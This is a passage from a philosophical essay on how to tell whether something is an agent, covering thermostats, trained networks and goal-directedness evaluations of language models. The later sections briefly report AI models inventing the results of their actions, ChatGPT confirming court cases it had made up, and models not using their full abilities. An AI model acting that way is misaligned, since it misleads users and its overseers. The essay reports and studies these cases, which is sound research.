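To see how the reconstruction works, suppose a system bets on whether a hidden lamp is on. It wins or loses the same amount either way, and we don't know how often the lamp is on. We tell the system that we have forced the lamp off with some probability and otherwise left it alone. The system bets that the lamp is on while this probability is low, and switches to betting that it is off when the probability reaches 3/8. At that point the lamp must be equally likely to be on or off, so 5/8 of its normal chance of being on equals 1/2. From the system's bets alone,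 we can therefore work out that the lamp is normally on 80% of the time.

We can then repeat the experiment twice, first with a wall switch forced up and then with it forced down. If the system changes its bet at a different point, the switch affects the lamp, and we can calculate by how much. By combining many such changes, Richens and Everitt can recover even the causal links between variables that the system never observes.

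Because real systems make mistakes, another version of the theorem covers systems whose decisions are never worse than the best ones by more than a fixed amount. An observer can work out an approximate causal model from their decisions, though it may leave out weak causal links. For small mistakes, the largest possible error in the model grows in proportion to the size of the mistakes. Conversely, a further theorem shows that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any of these changes.

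The theorem does not cover every agent. It holds for almost all decision problems, with exceptions such as those where a variable affects how much the outcome varies but not its average. It requires the system to cope with a very wide range of changes, although Richens and Everitt expect that coping with a narrower range would still reveal part of the model. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings on which their success depends, such as bets and diagnoses. It does not apply to the mouse, whose choice affects where it ends up. Richens and Everitt say they made this restriction mainly to simplify the proofs and expect it can be removed.

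The requirement to adapt without practice matters more for comparing criteria. The mouse had many trials to adjust after each change. A mouse that repeats whatever has recently brought it cheese would eventually pass the adaptation test without knowing anything about ice. So passing Kenton and colleagues' test does not show that a system has a model of the world. To show that, we would have to tell the system about a new change and look at its first choice.

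### What remains of the gap between behaviour and mind

For realists about beliefs, behaviour can only be evidence of the right internal states. The theorem strengthens that evidence, because a system that responds well to every change from the start cannot merely be following a few habits that happen to work. Its policy must contain as much information about causes as a causal model does.

But the theorem does not show what form the information takes. Richens and Everitt say that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who knew the whole policy could answer the same causal questions. This would also be true of a lookup table that listed the best decision for every possible change. Davidson's account of belief requires separate states that represent the ice or the cheese and that the system can combine in reasoning. Even a system too small to contain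 the lookup table might lack such states.

This affects how we should read definitions that require a model in addition to adaptation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts the adaptation criterion but also requires that an agent can represent how its actions relate to outcomes. If "represent" only means containing the information, a system that adapts to every change from the start already meets this requirement, at least for the decisions the theorem covers. The requirement adds something if a system adapts slowly or to only a few changes, or if "represent" means what Davidson would mean by it.

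The theorem is also more informative about a system's beliefs than about its desires. Richens and Everitt assume what counts as success and work out what the system must know. In the lamp example, we could calculate how often the lamp was on only because we knew that the system had as much to gain from either bet. If a correct bet on "on" had been worth twice as much to it as a correct bet on "off", and a wrong bet nothing, it would have switched its bet when the lamp's chance of being on fell to 1/3. A switch at 3/8 would then have meant that the lamp was normally on only 53% of the time. The experiments of Kenton and colleagues can help, since they are designed to find out what a system adapts for, but they rely on the assumption that the system knows about the changes and responds to them in the best way. The investigator still has to work out beliefs and desires together, but choosing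 the changes herself gives her many more ways to check her assumptions than she would have if she could only watch.

Neither approach tests for commitment. The delivery robot has no persistent goals, yet it could adapt perfectly to every change in the roads and in the value of its parcels, and its decisions might show that it has an excellent model of the town.

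## Judging accidents

The adaptation test needs many trials, or at least an agent that the investigator can tell about a change. But people often have to judge something that happened only once, and the result may not be what anyone was aiming at. For example, a man empties his cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, and spills coffee. A climber wishes he could drop his companion, and the thought frightens him so much that he does. A rock rolls into a pipe, fits it exactly and stops the water.

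We might call all of these accidents. The man's action had a result he didn't intend. The climber got the result he wanted, but only by luck. The rock may be useful to whoever lives downhill, but nothing aimed it at the pipe. The man and the climber are agents whatever we decide about these events, so we only need to judge what happened, whereas with the rock we have to judge whether it is an agent.

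### Spilling the coffee

In his 1971 essay "Agency", Davidson compared three ways of spilling coffee. In the first, a man spills it on purpose. In the second, he empties his cup on purpose but believes it contains tea. In the third, someone jogs his hand. We can correctly say "he spilled the coffee" in all three cases, so the verb doesn't show whether he acted.

The man who thought he had tea, like the woman who unknowingly alerted a burglar, did something unintentional by doing something else on purpose, so the spill was his action. If someone jogs his hand, the spill is not his action, because there is no description under which he spilled anything intentionally.

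Davidson also applied the test to mistakes. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, although people can pretend to. Misreading a sign is still an action, because it is a way of reading the sign, which the person was doing intentionally. Saying that something made a mistake in this sense implies that it was trying to do something else, so a rolling rock can't make one.

An investigator has to be careful about which event she is judging. Suppose a man walks across a room on purpose and trips on the edge of a rug. The walking was an action, but the tripping was a separate event that happened to him. Because his walking caused him to trip, he did in a sense trip himself, and that was an unintentional action. If she treated a cause and its effect as one event, she would have to count almost every fall as an action.

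### The frightened climber

In a 1973 essay, Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hand opens. They would have been his reasons if he had let go on purpose, but he never chose to let go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such "deviant causal chains" have been the most serious problem for the standard causal theory of action.

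A causal chain can also go wrong after the person has acted. In a case Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally, so he acted, but it seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally. The climber is the harder case for a test of agency, because Davidson's conditions imply that there was an action when there was none.

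People can succeed by luck without a strange chain of causes. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil credits Christoph Lumer with the point that people can also reach their aims through a mistaken belief. For example, a diner who wants the chef to hear her praise might ask a waiter to pass it on, not realising that the "waiter" is the chef.

Requiring an intention as well as a desire and a belief doesn't help. As Keil points out, the climber could decide to let go and then lose control of his hands because the decision unnerves him. Philosophers have therefore tried to say more about *how* the mental state must cause the movement.

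Alfred Mele suggested in 1992 that forming the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing intervening. This excludes the climber's case, because his fright came between his decision and his movement. But nerve signals always come between a decision and the movement of a hand, so we need to know which intermediate steps are allowed. Mele later described agents built so that any outside interference with the normal control of their movements shuts those movements down. Fright could not make a climber built this way let go. Mele acknowledged that he was stipulating this, and left open whether humans are built that way.

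**Matching the plan.** Mele and Paul Moser proposed that the result must come about roughly as the agent planned. The gunman's plan did not include pigs, so he did not kill intentionally. Keil objects that events always differ a little from our plans, and that plans leave out most details. A gunman who aims at the heart and hits the neck has still killed intentionally, so we would have to say how large a difference matters. Keil also considers whether someone could intend a result *however* it comes about, so that no route to it would be deviant. He doubts that such intentions exist, because they would blur the distinction between what we do and what happens to us. The proposal also doesn't help with the climber, because if he planned to open his hand so that the other man would fall, events went exactly to plan.

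Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith count a movement as intentional only if it is sensitive to what the agent needs to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to a version of the climber case in which the rope is stickier, or a safety latch fastens it to his hips. A climber letting go on purpose would shake off the rope or undo the latch, but the frightened climber's hand would just open as before.

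This gives the right answer about the climber and gives an investigator something to look for. It also explains when an unexpected event makes a success lucky. If the gunman had noticed the pigs and fired to make them stampede, the stampede would have been part of his plan, and the killing would have been intentional.

A movement can be intentional even if the person can't correct it once it has begun. A darts player can't steer the dart after throwing it, but he would have thrown differently if the board had been further away. A harder problem is that a movement might respond to circumstances in the wrong way. Suppose a climber became more frightened the more the rope stuck, and his hand opened wider as a result. His movements would be adjusted to the rope as well as a murderer's would. We could add that he must respond *because* he understands what letting go requires, but then we need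 to exclude deviant ways for his understanding to cause the response.

**Reliable guidance.** Kieran Setiya, like Frankfurt, appeals to guidance. He holds that when someone acts intentionally, a desire causes the behaviour and continues to guide it. The climber's desire caused the movement but did not guide it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Frankfurt's idea as an alternative to causal theories, not a repair to them. But we still have to distinguish a person's guidance from that of a mechanism inside her, as Frankfurt's own example of the widening pupils shows.

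Others require a reliable mechanism to connect the intention with the movement, and some leave its details to science. David Armstrong compared deviant cases to a computer that produces a result because of an internal fault. Keil replies that nothing in the climber's body has to be physiologically abnormal. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which count as side effects only because nobody wanted them. A chemist could not identify them as side effects from the chemistry alone. Similarly, a physiologist could describe how fright opens a hand, but she would need to know what the climber was trying to do before she could call this deviant.

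More recent proposals appeal to attention, to the detailed intentions that control particular movements, or to the mechanisms behind flexible behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still no agreed solution, though some philosophers argue that rival theories of action have similar problems. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causation. Keil defends him by arguing that excluding every deviant case would require exceptionless laws connecting beliefs and desires to actions, and Davidson had argued that there are no such laws.

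This failure matters more for a definition than for a test. A definition has to be right about every imaginable climber, including one whose fear happens to produce the movements the rope requires. An investigator only has to decide whether this climber let go on purpose, and sensitivity is usually a good guide to that. She can't repeat the event with a stickier rope, so she relies on indirect evidence. The climber was probably responding to what his aim required if he first undid a latch or waited until nobody was watching, and probably wasn't if he grabbed at the rope as it slipped.

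### The rock in the pipe

*Discovering Agents* uses the rock to criticise the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares how well a system's behaviour fits a goal with how well it fits a mechanical rule. The objection is that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that blocks a pipe does exactly what something trying to stop the water would do, so the method might count it as an agent.

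We can check this by applying the calculation that Orseau and colleagues used for their triangle. Suppose that each day the rock could stay put or shift in one of three directions, and that its situation never changes. One of four possible goals is to keep the flow of water as low as possible, and staying put is the only way to achieve it. If the rock stays put for *n* days, then with equal priors:

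odds in favour of a goal-seeker = (*n* + 2)(*n* + 3) ÷ 24

After 10 days the odds are 6.5 to 1 that the rock is a goal-seeker, and after 100 days they are about 438 to 1, so the objection is correct for this version of the method. The calculation allows a device to respond to its situation in any way, with any amount of randomness. It doesn't give "always stay put" more weight for being simple, but the goal specifies staying put from the start.

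The result changes if we penalise rules and goals for each bit of their description, as Orseau and colleagues propose for the general version of their method. "Never move" is a very short rule. "Keep the flow as low as possible" is a longer goal, because it has to specify what the flow is. Suppose the rule takes 3 bits and the goal takes 8. The difference of 5 bits makes a device 32 times more likely than an agent. Both predict the rock's behaviour perfectly, so watching the rock for longer doesn't change that ratio.

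A penalty for complexity therefore avoids classifying the rock as an agent, but it can also lead us to classify an agent as a device. A plumber might stop a leak by holding her hand over the end of a pipe for an hour. If we record only whether she moves, she does the same as the rock, so the simplest description is again "never move" and the method would classify her as a device. If the pipe were wider, she would adapt by using both hands, while the rock would let water past. This difference distinguishes them, but no penalty for complexity can do so if their recorded behaviour is identical.

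Counting the bits needed to state the goal also fails to exclude complicated accidents. Suppose a heap of scrap valves happens to keep the flow at exactly ten litres a minute in 24 different situations, each of which allows four responses. A full list of its responses takes 48 bits. If the goal of ten litres a minute takes 15 bits to state, and only one response achieves it in each situation, the goal-based description is 33 bits shorter. This gives odds of over 8 billion to 1 in favour of a goal-seeker, even though nobody arranged the valves to produce that flow.

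This isn't much of a practical objection. Random responses would all be right only once in about 280 trillion tries, so anyone who found such valves should suspect that somebody had arranged them. But the example does support a point by Kenton and colleagues that a complexity penalty cannot fully answer. The penalty makes accidental fits less likely to mislead us, but it doesn't test whether a particular fit is accidental.

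### Luck and a single result

Measuring how good a result is doesn't show whether it was lucky either. In the earlier example of ten lamps, having the first seven on counted as 7 bits of optimisation, but a random setting has a 1 in 128 chance of doing as well. Among 1,000 randomly set panels, about eight will have the first seven lamps on. Anyone who looked only at those eight would wrongly conclude that an optimiser had set them.

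To judge a single panel, we also need to know how common optimisers are. Suppose that one panel in 1,000 has an operator who wants the first seven lamps on, and the rest are set at random. Each time, we scramble the panel, wait, and look at the result:

| Successes in a row | Chance of this at random | Probability of an operator who always succeeds | Probability of an operator who succeeds half the time |
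|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 128 | 11% | 6% |
| 2 | 1 in 16,384 | 94% | 80% |

Luck is still the better explanation after one success, but after two, an operator is. The scrambling is essential because, without it, the lamps would still be on when we looked again, and we would learn nothing from the second look.

Repetition rules out a series of separate accidents, but not a single accident with lasting effects. A rock that once happened to roll into the right pipe will stop the water every day. To detect this, we have to change something the result depends on, for instance by pulling the rock out and seeing whether anything puts it back.

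### When a competent agent fails

An agent can also be good at a task and still fail at it. Suppose the operator is about to switch on the seventh lamp when a fuse blows and every lamp goes out. If we rank configurations by how many of the first seven lamps are on, this is the worst result, so it scores zero on the bits measure. The score would be the same if the fuse had blown and nobody had touched the panel.

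The intention test gives a better answer here. The operator was switching on lamps on purpose, even though she didn't get the result she wanted. Her action was a failure only relative to what she was trying to do, as in Davidson's examples of misreading and miscalculating.

Someone who has only results to go on can still avoid giving one failure too much weight. When chance rarely produces a success, a success is much stronger evidence for an agent than a failure is against one. Suppose a skilled operator succeeds 90% of the time. A failure is then about ten times more likely if the panel is set at random than if she is operating it, but a success is about 115 times more likely if she is operating it. After one failure and one success, the odds in favour of an operator are more than 11 times what they were at the start.

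Checking whether an agent does better than chance over many tries doesn't help if he has no skill. A beginner who doesn't know which switch controls which lamp may do no better than chance however often he tries. To detect his aim, we have to look at how he responds to the results. If he stops pressing switches when the first seven lamps are on, and starts again when someone turns one off, he is probably trying to keep them on, even if he is a very poor optimiser.

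### What would have happened otherwise

Philosophers of action and researchers who study optimisation started from different problems, but both came to rely on what would have happened in other circumstances. We check whether the behaviour would have changed as the supposed aim required if, for example, the climber's rope had been stickier or the pipe had been wider in the case of the rock. If someone had set the lamps differently beforehand, a competent operator would still have ended up with the first seven on.

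We need to ask about the behaviour and not just the result, as the case of Filan's Go player showed. If a third climber had been ready to cut the rope, the companion would have fallen whether or not the first climber dropped him on purpose. Davidson answered such cases by saying that even if other forces would have made a person do the same thing anyway, whether he does it *intentionally* still depends on him.

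The most useful changes to consider are those that alter what the agent must do to get what it wants, such as making the rope stick. Some other changes would affect the behaviour without showing whether it was intentional. A murderous climber who let go on purpose might have lost his nerve if his companion had looked up at him. The frightened climber might have held on if he had slept better, but that wouldn't mean he let go on purpose.

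These tests concern what a thing would do now, so they can't show whether it came to be that way by accident. An exact physical copy of a person produced by chance, like Swampman in the philosophical thought experiment, would shake off a sticky rope as readily as any person would.

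## Judging designed artefacts and trained networks

A person produced by chance has no maker whose purpose could explain what he does. A thermostat, however, keeps a room at 20 degrees because its maker and owner want it to. We therefore need to ask both whether it meets any of the criteria for agency and whether the goal it seems to pursue is its own.

### The thermostat under each criterion

| Criterion | Does a thermostat meet it? |
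|---|---|
| Intention | No. Cold air causes it to switch the heater on, but it has no reason for doing so. |
| Planning | No. It commits to nothing in advance and has no steps to work out. |
| Negative feedback | Yes, with its heater and room. The gap between the temperature and the setting controls the heater. |
| Optimisation in bits | Some, with its heater and room. If the unheated room would be near 20 degrees for one hour in 64, finding it there counts as 6 bits. |
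| Optimising system | Yes, with its heater and room, in any weather the heater can cope with. |
| Search | No. It compares a temperature with a setting, not one action with another. |
| Intentional stance | Borderline. |
| Adapting to consequences | Not alone, but yes together with its creation process. |

John McCarthy would have questioned the first verdict. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he ascribed to a thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, but he thought they were legitimate and that such a simple case makes it clearer what ascribing a belief involves.

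The three beliefs McCarthy ascribed to a thermostat fall well short of what Davidson required of a belief, because they never combine with anything else. If the heater breaks, the thermostat will keep signalling that the room is too cold. A tenant who believed the room was too cold and knew the heater was broken would put the two together and fetch a blanket.

The intentional stance gives a less definite answer. Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain this stance. They put it on a "knife edge" because its switching rule and its goal are about equally easy to state. Suppose each description takes 10 bits. Both predict every switch, so watching the thermostat for longer won't change the odds between them.

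Altering the heater, as in *Discovering Agents*, could make the two descriptions predict different behaviour. If the heater cools the room instead, the thermostat will switch it on at 18 degrees and leave it running as the room gets colder. We would expect this from the mechanical rule but not from the goal, at least once the thermostat has had plenty of time to learn about the change.

The philosopher Christian List also argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a thermostat is not a choice-making agent. He would call something a choice-making agent only if describing it that way explained its behaviour clearly better than a description without choices. For a thermostat, the mechanical explanation works well and is arguably simpler.

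*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* excludes the thermostat for a different reason. It divides systems into those that only react, those that also have a memory but follow a fixed rule, and those whose own activity changes the rule. Only systems in the third group can be agents, though not all of them are. The paper puts ordinary on/off thermostats in the first group and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are much the same thing, in the second, so neither can be an agent. A thermostat that learned from past evenings how fast a room warms up might belong to the third, although the paper says that adjusting a threshold is not enough.

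### Whose purpose an artefact has

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle replied to McCarthy that talk of a thermostat's beliefs is only a metaphor. He argued that people make tools to serve their own purposes, and then find it natural to speak as if the tools had those purposes. Philosophers often say that an artefact's purposes are "derived" from people, whose own purposes are "original".

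Suppose a lamp just below a thermostat warms it. The thermostat keeps the air around itself at 20 degrees while the rest of the room falls to 15. The tenant will complain that the thermostat isn't working properly, but it is still controlling the temperature at its sensor. This counts as a mistake only because people want the room to be warm.

Dennett made a similar point in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. It cannot distinguish them from Panamanian quarter-balboas, so it accepts both. In America, accepting a quarter-balboa is an error. If someone installs the same machine in Panama to collect quarter-balboas, accepting one is correct and accepting an American quarter is the error.

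Searle could agree with all of this, but Dennett disagreed with him about people. Dennett imagined a man who has himself put into hibernation to see the twenty-fifth century. To protect his capsule, the man builds a robot that can move it, find energy and avoid danger. He can't foresee what the robot will encounter, so he lets it set its own intermediate goals, and it may end up with projects he would never have approved. On Searle's view, all the robot's purposes would still be borrowed from the man. Dennett drew on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living bodies as survival machines for genes, and argued that if the robot's purposes are borrowed from its maker, ours are borrowed from natural selection. He accepted this conclusion but denied that it makes our purposes any less real.

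One might object that natural selection has no desires, and so has no purposes to pass on. Dennett answered that there can be good reasons for a design even if nobody ever thought of them. This is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks a reason must be somebody's reason.

But where a goal came from doesn't settle who has it now. A woman may take up carpentry only because her father wants her to, and carry on long after he has changed his mind. We can ask whether an artefact would keep pursuing a result its maker no longer wanted, and whether it would find new ways to do so when the old ones failed. A thermostat would keep holding the room at 20 degrees until someone turned the dial, but it would never find a new way to do it. The sleeper's robot might do both, so it has a much better claim to a goal of its own.

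### Whether to count the creation process

Kenton and colleagues treat the designers' ability to adapt as a reason to call the thermostat an agent, because they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

But many things that nobody would call agents also adapt if we include their makers or users. A plumber who wedges a rock into a pipe would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together adapt. So do a bottle cap and its manufacturer. Including the creation process distinguishes the plumber's rock from one that rolled into the pipe by accident, but it doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a doorstop.

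In all these cases, only the person adapts. Suppose the company that made a thermostat closes down. Nobody there will redesign it if heaters change, so the thermostat and its creation process together no longer adapt, even though the device itself hasn't changed. This suggests that the agency was in the designers.

The larger system that includes the designers can still be the right one to judge. Someone who wants to know what next year's thermostats will be like should consider what their designers are trying to achieve. But to predict what a particular thermostat will do this winter if its wiring fails, she should judge the thermostat on its own, because its designers won't be there to fix it.

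### Selecting behaviour instead of designing it

An engineer who designs a thermostat decides what each part does, whereas one who trains a neural network mostly decides how to score its behaviour and leaves the rest to the learning algorithm. She selects among behaviours without choosing the mechanism that produces them, as a dog breeder can select for herding without knowing anything about dogs' brains.

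This makes the engineer's purpose a poorer guide to what the network will do. Two networks might score equally well in training but behave differently in conditions that training didn't include. The engineer can't rule this out by reading the design, because nobody wrote a design that detailed.

Creating a trained network involves more than a person using tools. Kenton and colleagues regard the process of training a system by reward as an agent, but not, in general, the policy that results from it. If the surroundings change and training continues, the algorithm will find a different policy without anyone redesigning anything. However, the engineer chose the reward, and she would probably change it if she disliked the results. The engineer and the training process together can therefore adapt to things that training alone cannot, such as a customer's complaint. An investigator needs to say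 whether she is judging the policy, the training process, or the training process together with the engineer.

### Frozen and adapting policies

AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined a search with a "policy network" that proposes moves. Orseau and colleagues find this network easier to describe by its goal than by its weights, and they point out that it plays well even without the search. They conclude that the intentional stance can suit a system very well even if the system only reacts. The network might still look ahead internally, as networks that play chess seem to.

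Now suppose the network's settings are frozen after training. The machine that places its stones then develops a fault, and every stone lands one point to the left of its intended position. The network still responds sensibly to each new position on the board, but it never aims one point to the right to compensate. A human player would do so after a few moves, and the network would have learned to do so if it had trained with the faulty machine. The frozen network therefore fails the adaptation test, although its earlier games were strong evidence for describing it as a goal-seeker.

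A language model's settings usually stay fixed while people use it, but its input can include the whole conversation so far. Suppose a model plays Go through the same faulty machine. After four moves it has enough evidence that its stones are landing too far left, and it starts aiming one point to the right. Whether its policy has changed depends on what we count as the policy's input. The rule relating the whole conversation to the next move is the same as before, but the rule relating the board position to the next move is different.

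The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. If every move is a trial, the model learns from the first four and passes. If every game is a trial and begins with a new conversation, the model makes the same four mistakes in each game. An agent built on the model could avoid this by saving a note about the fault and reading it before the next game.

| System | Can adapt during a game | Can adapt from one game to the next without retraining |
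|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's policy network, frozen | No | No |
| Language model that sees its earlier moves | Yes | No |
| Agent that also keeps notes | Yes | Yes |

The information-processing hierarchy also leaves open whether a conversation counts as a memory that a fixed rule uses or as something that changes the rule. The model could be an agent only if the conversation counts as changing the rule.

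Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, accepts that a language model is a fixed function when it runs, but thinks the difference between *executing* a policy and *generating* one matters more. Some programs that manage groups of computers execute a policy by comparing the actual state of the machines with the desired one and applying corrections that a developer chose in advance. An agent built on a language model can generate a policy by taking a goal in ordinary language, along with tools that its designers never modelled for that task, and putting together a course of action. This distinction describes well what is new about such agents, but it concerns how much the designers had to specify. It doesn't show that the goal belongs to the agent rather than to the user who typed it.

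### Language models as candidates

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that artificial systems which learn by reward can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thought that those which also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons. If agency depends on learning from the effects of one's own outputs, a network trained only to predict existing text is a poor candidate, because its predictions don't change the text. But companies commonly train language models further by reward, so the argument may apply to those models.

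In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung profiles each system on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. These profiles help to distinguish a language model from an agent built on it. Giving a model a web browser and a bank account greatly increases its direct impact, and letting it run for a week without instructions increases its autonomy. Neither change makes it act for reasons if it didn't already.

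List makes a more general case for intentional agency in AI. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to achieve or rankings of such states. He thinks we have good reason to ascribe both to many AI systems, because a description of their algorithms alone would not capture what they can do. Similarly, he argues, a list of a voter's neural activity would be a bad explanation of why she voted as she did, even though her neurons were involved.

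Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only produce text that is statistically likely to follow their input. They might add that a model can give inconsistent answers to different users, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. In reply, List uses Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a system trained only to predict text could still develop beliefs if having them improved its predictions, just as people form accurate beliefs about a city because it helps them get around. Experiments are needed to find out whether this has happened. List cites a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models represent places and times in ways that stayed stable when the wording of the prompt changed.

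Another objection is that many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is only dormant. This seems right, since a person who waits for orders is still an agent when she carries them out.

List's own test is harder to apply consistently. He denies that a chess computer is a choice-making agent, because a fixed rule could describe how it gets from one position to the next. But he notes that if we need the computer's objective to state this rule, the description may still include choice. Dennett had already argued that nobody can predict a good chess computer in practice without assuming that it is trying to win. If List allows language models to qualify because mechanical explanations of them are impractical, strong chess programs seem to qualify as well.

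### Measuring whether models use their abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate how hard a model pursues a goal from how capable it is. They define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

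One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement is typically wrong by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 is typically wrong by 0.2 cm.

The researchers tested how well a model *can* measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 times how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. For example, with a certain set of four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, while the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If a model's measuring ability would get it to 16.8 cm but its towers average 16.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of the 1.8 cm its ability allows, so its score is 0.67. Comparing it with a perfect builder would give 0.60,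 but that score would also reflect its limited measuring ability.

In the other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers despite random disturbances and distractions, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with three, four and five blocks, running each setting 30 times.

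Most of the models did not use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers could not be certain that these two fell short. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring its performance up to its full ability.

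The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the researchers were measuring something stable. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which tower to build. The researchers tested whether the longer text explained this drop in performance and found that it did not.

A model could also score low because its developers trained it to give short answers or finish quickly, and it puts those goals ahead of building the tower. Everitt and colleagues accept this and claim to measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They also left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their actions, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems that have since replaced these eight.

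A high score also doesn't show that something is an agent. A thermostat does everything it can to keep a room at 20 degrees, so it would score 1 by this formula, while a lazy builder, who is certainly an agent, might score 0.5.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports how well GPT-OSS-20B, a newer reasoning model, finds its way through grids. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions.

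The researchers then put a locked door in the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took the model off the best route, 75% were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.

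Neither the user nor, presumably, the developers wanted the model to collect useless keys, so this is a small example of how training can produce a tendency that nobody chose. It doesn't show that the model wants keys, because a habit would have the same effect. The overtrained rats, for example, kept pressing a lever out of habit for food they no longer wanted.

The researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of its mistaken moves would have been optimal if this map had been correct. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, on an open grid two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so some mistakes would seem optimal even under a meaningless map. Changing the activity in single layers at the positions they had decoded did not change the model's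 behaviour, so the evidence that the map causes its moves is still weak.

### Whether an optimiser can respond to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no amount of such evidence could make today's language models agents. Sarma thinks an agent must be able to treat some actions as forbidden, not just as undesirable, and to stop when it is about to take one, even if it expects continuing to give the best result. According to Sarma, systems that only optimise can do neither, because they reduce every value to a single score and always try to increase it.

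The argument relies on how developers train language models. After a model has learned to predict text, people rank its answers, and a second model learns from those rankings how to score answers. Training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that score higher. The score combines accuracy, politeness and safety in one number, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Sarma's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked whether the decisions were real, ChatGPT said they were. Sarma thinks ChatGPT had not malfunctioned, because it was producing the kind of answer its training rewarded.

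One reply is that this confuses how training works with how the trained model works. Training maximises a score, but the resulting network need not calculate that score or try to increase it. It could contain a mechanism that stops it in certain situations, if networks with such a mechanism scored well. Natural selection also favoured our ancestors by a single measure, roughly how many descendants they left, and it produced people who refuse to do some things whatever they would gain. Sarma accepts that people use optimisation without being wholly governed by it, but the same might be true of a trained network.

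A single score can also protect a boundary better than Sarma suggests. Suppose a system gives an answer up to 10 points for helpfulness and subtracts 11 points if it makes a claim without evidence. Then no answer can be helpful enough to outweigh a violation that is certain. But if there is only a 5% chance that a claim lacks evidence, the expected penalty is 0.55 points, and the system will take that risk for one more point of helpfulness. Sarma could fairly say that this is still a trade-off. But a conscientious doctor also gives advice that she knows has a small chance of being wrong, and we don't conclude that she has no norms.

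Developers can also add a separate program that stops a model from taking any action on a given list. Sarma replies that such a program follows rules, whereas norms apply to situations that nobody anticipated. This distinction is reasonable, but it means the question depends partly on how well a system recognises new cases, which experiments could help to answer.

Even if Sarma is right about norms, language models may still have goals. List thinks moral responsibility requires a richer kind of agency than choosing between options does, and that animals such as apes probably have only the simpler kind. Sarma's conditions may be good for deciding whether to rely on a system's word in court or in a hospital, but they are very demanding as conditions for being an agent at all. A cat stalking a bird may not treat anything as forbidden, and if it doesn't, Sarma's definition classifies the cat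 as an instrument.

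## Judging evolved systems

Natural selection produced the cat, which has no maker or owner whose purposes it could be borrowing. The possible agents are therefore the cat, its genes and selection itself. People describe all three as agents when they say that a cat wants to catch a bird, that genes compete to leave copies of themselves, and that "mother nature" chooses the best traits and discards the worst. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, finds this last way of talking in popular culture. These claims need separate tests, because a cat could be an agent even if nothing chose its traits.

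### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can swim towards food, which biologists call chemotaxis. It swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run" for about a second. When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a more or less random direction.

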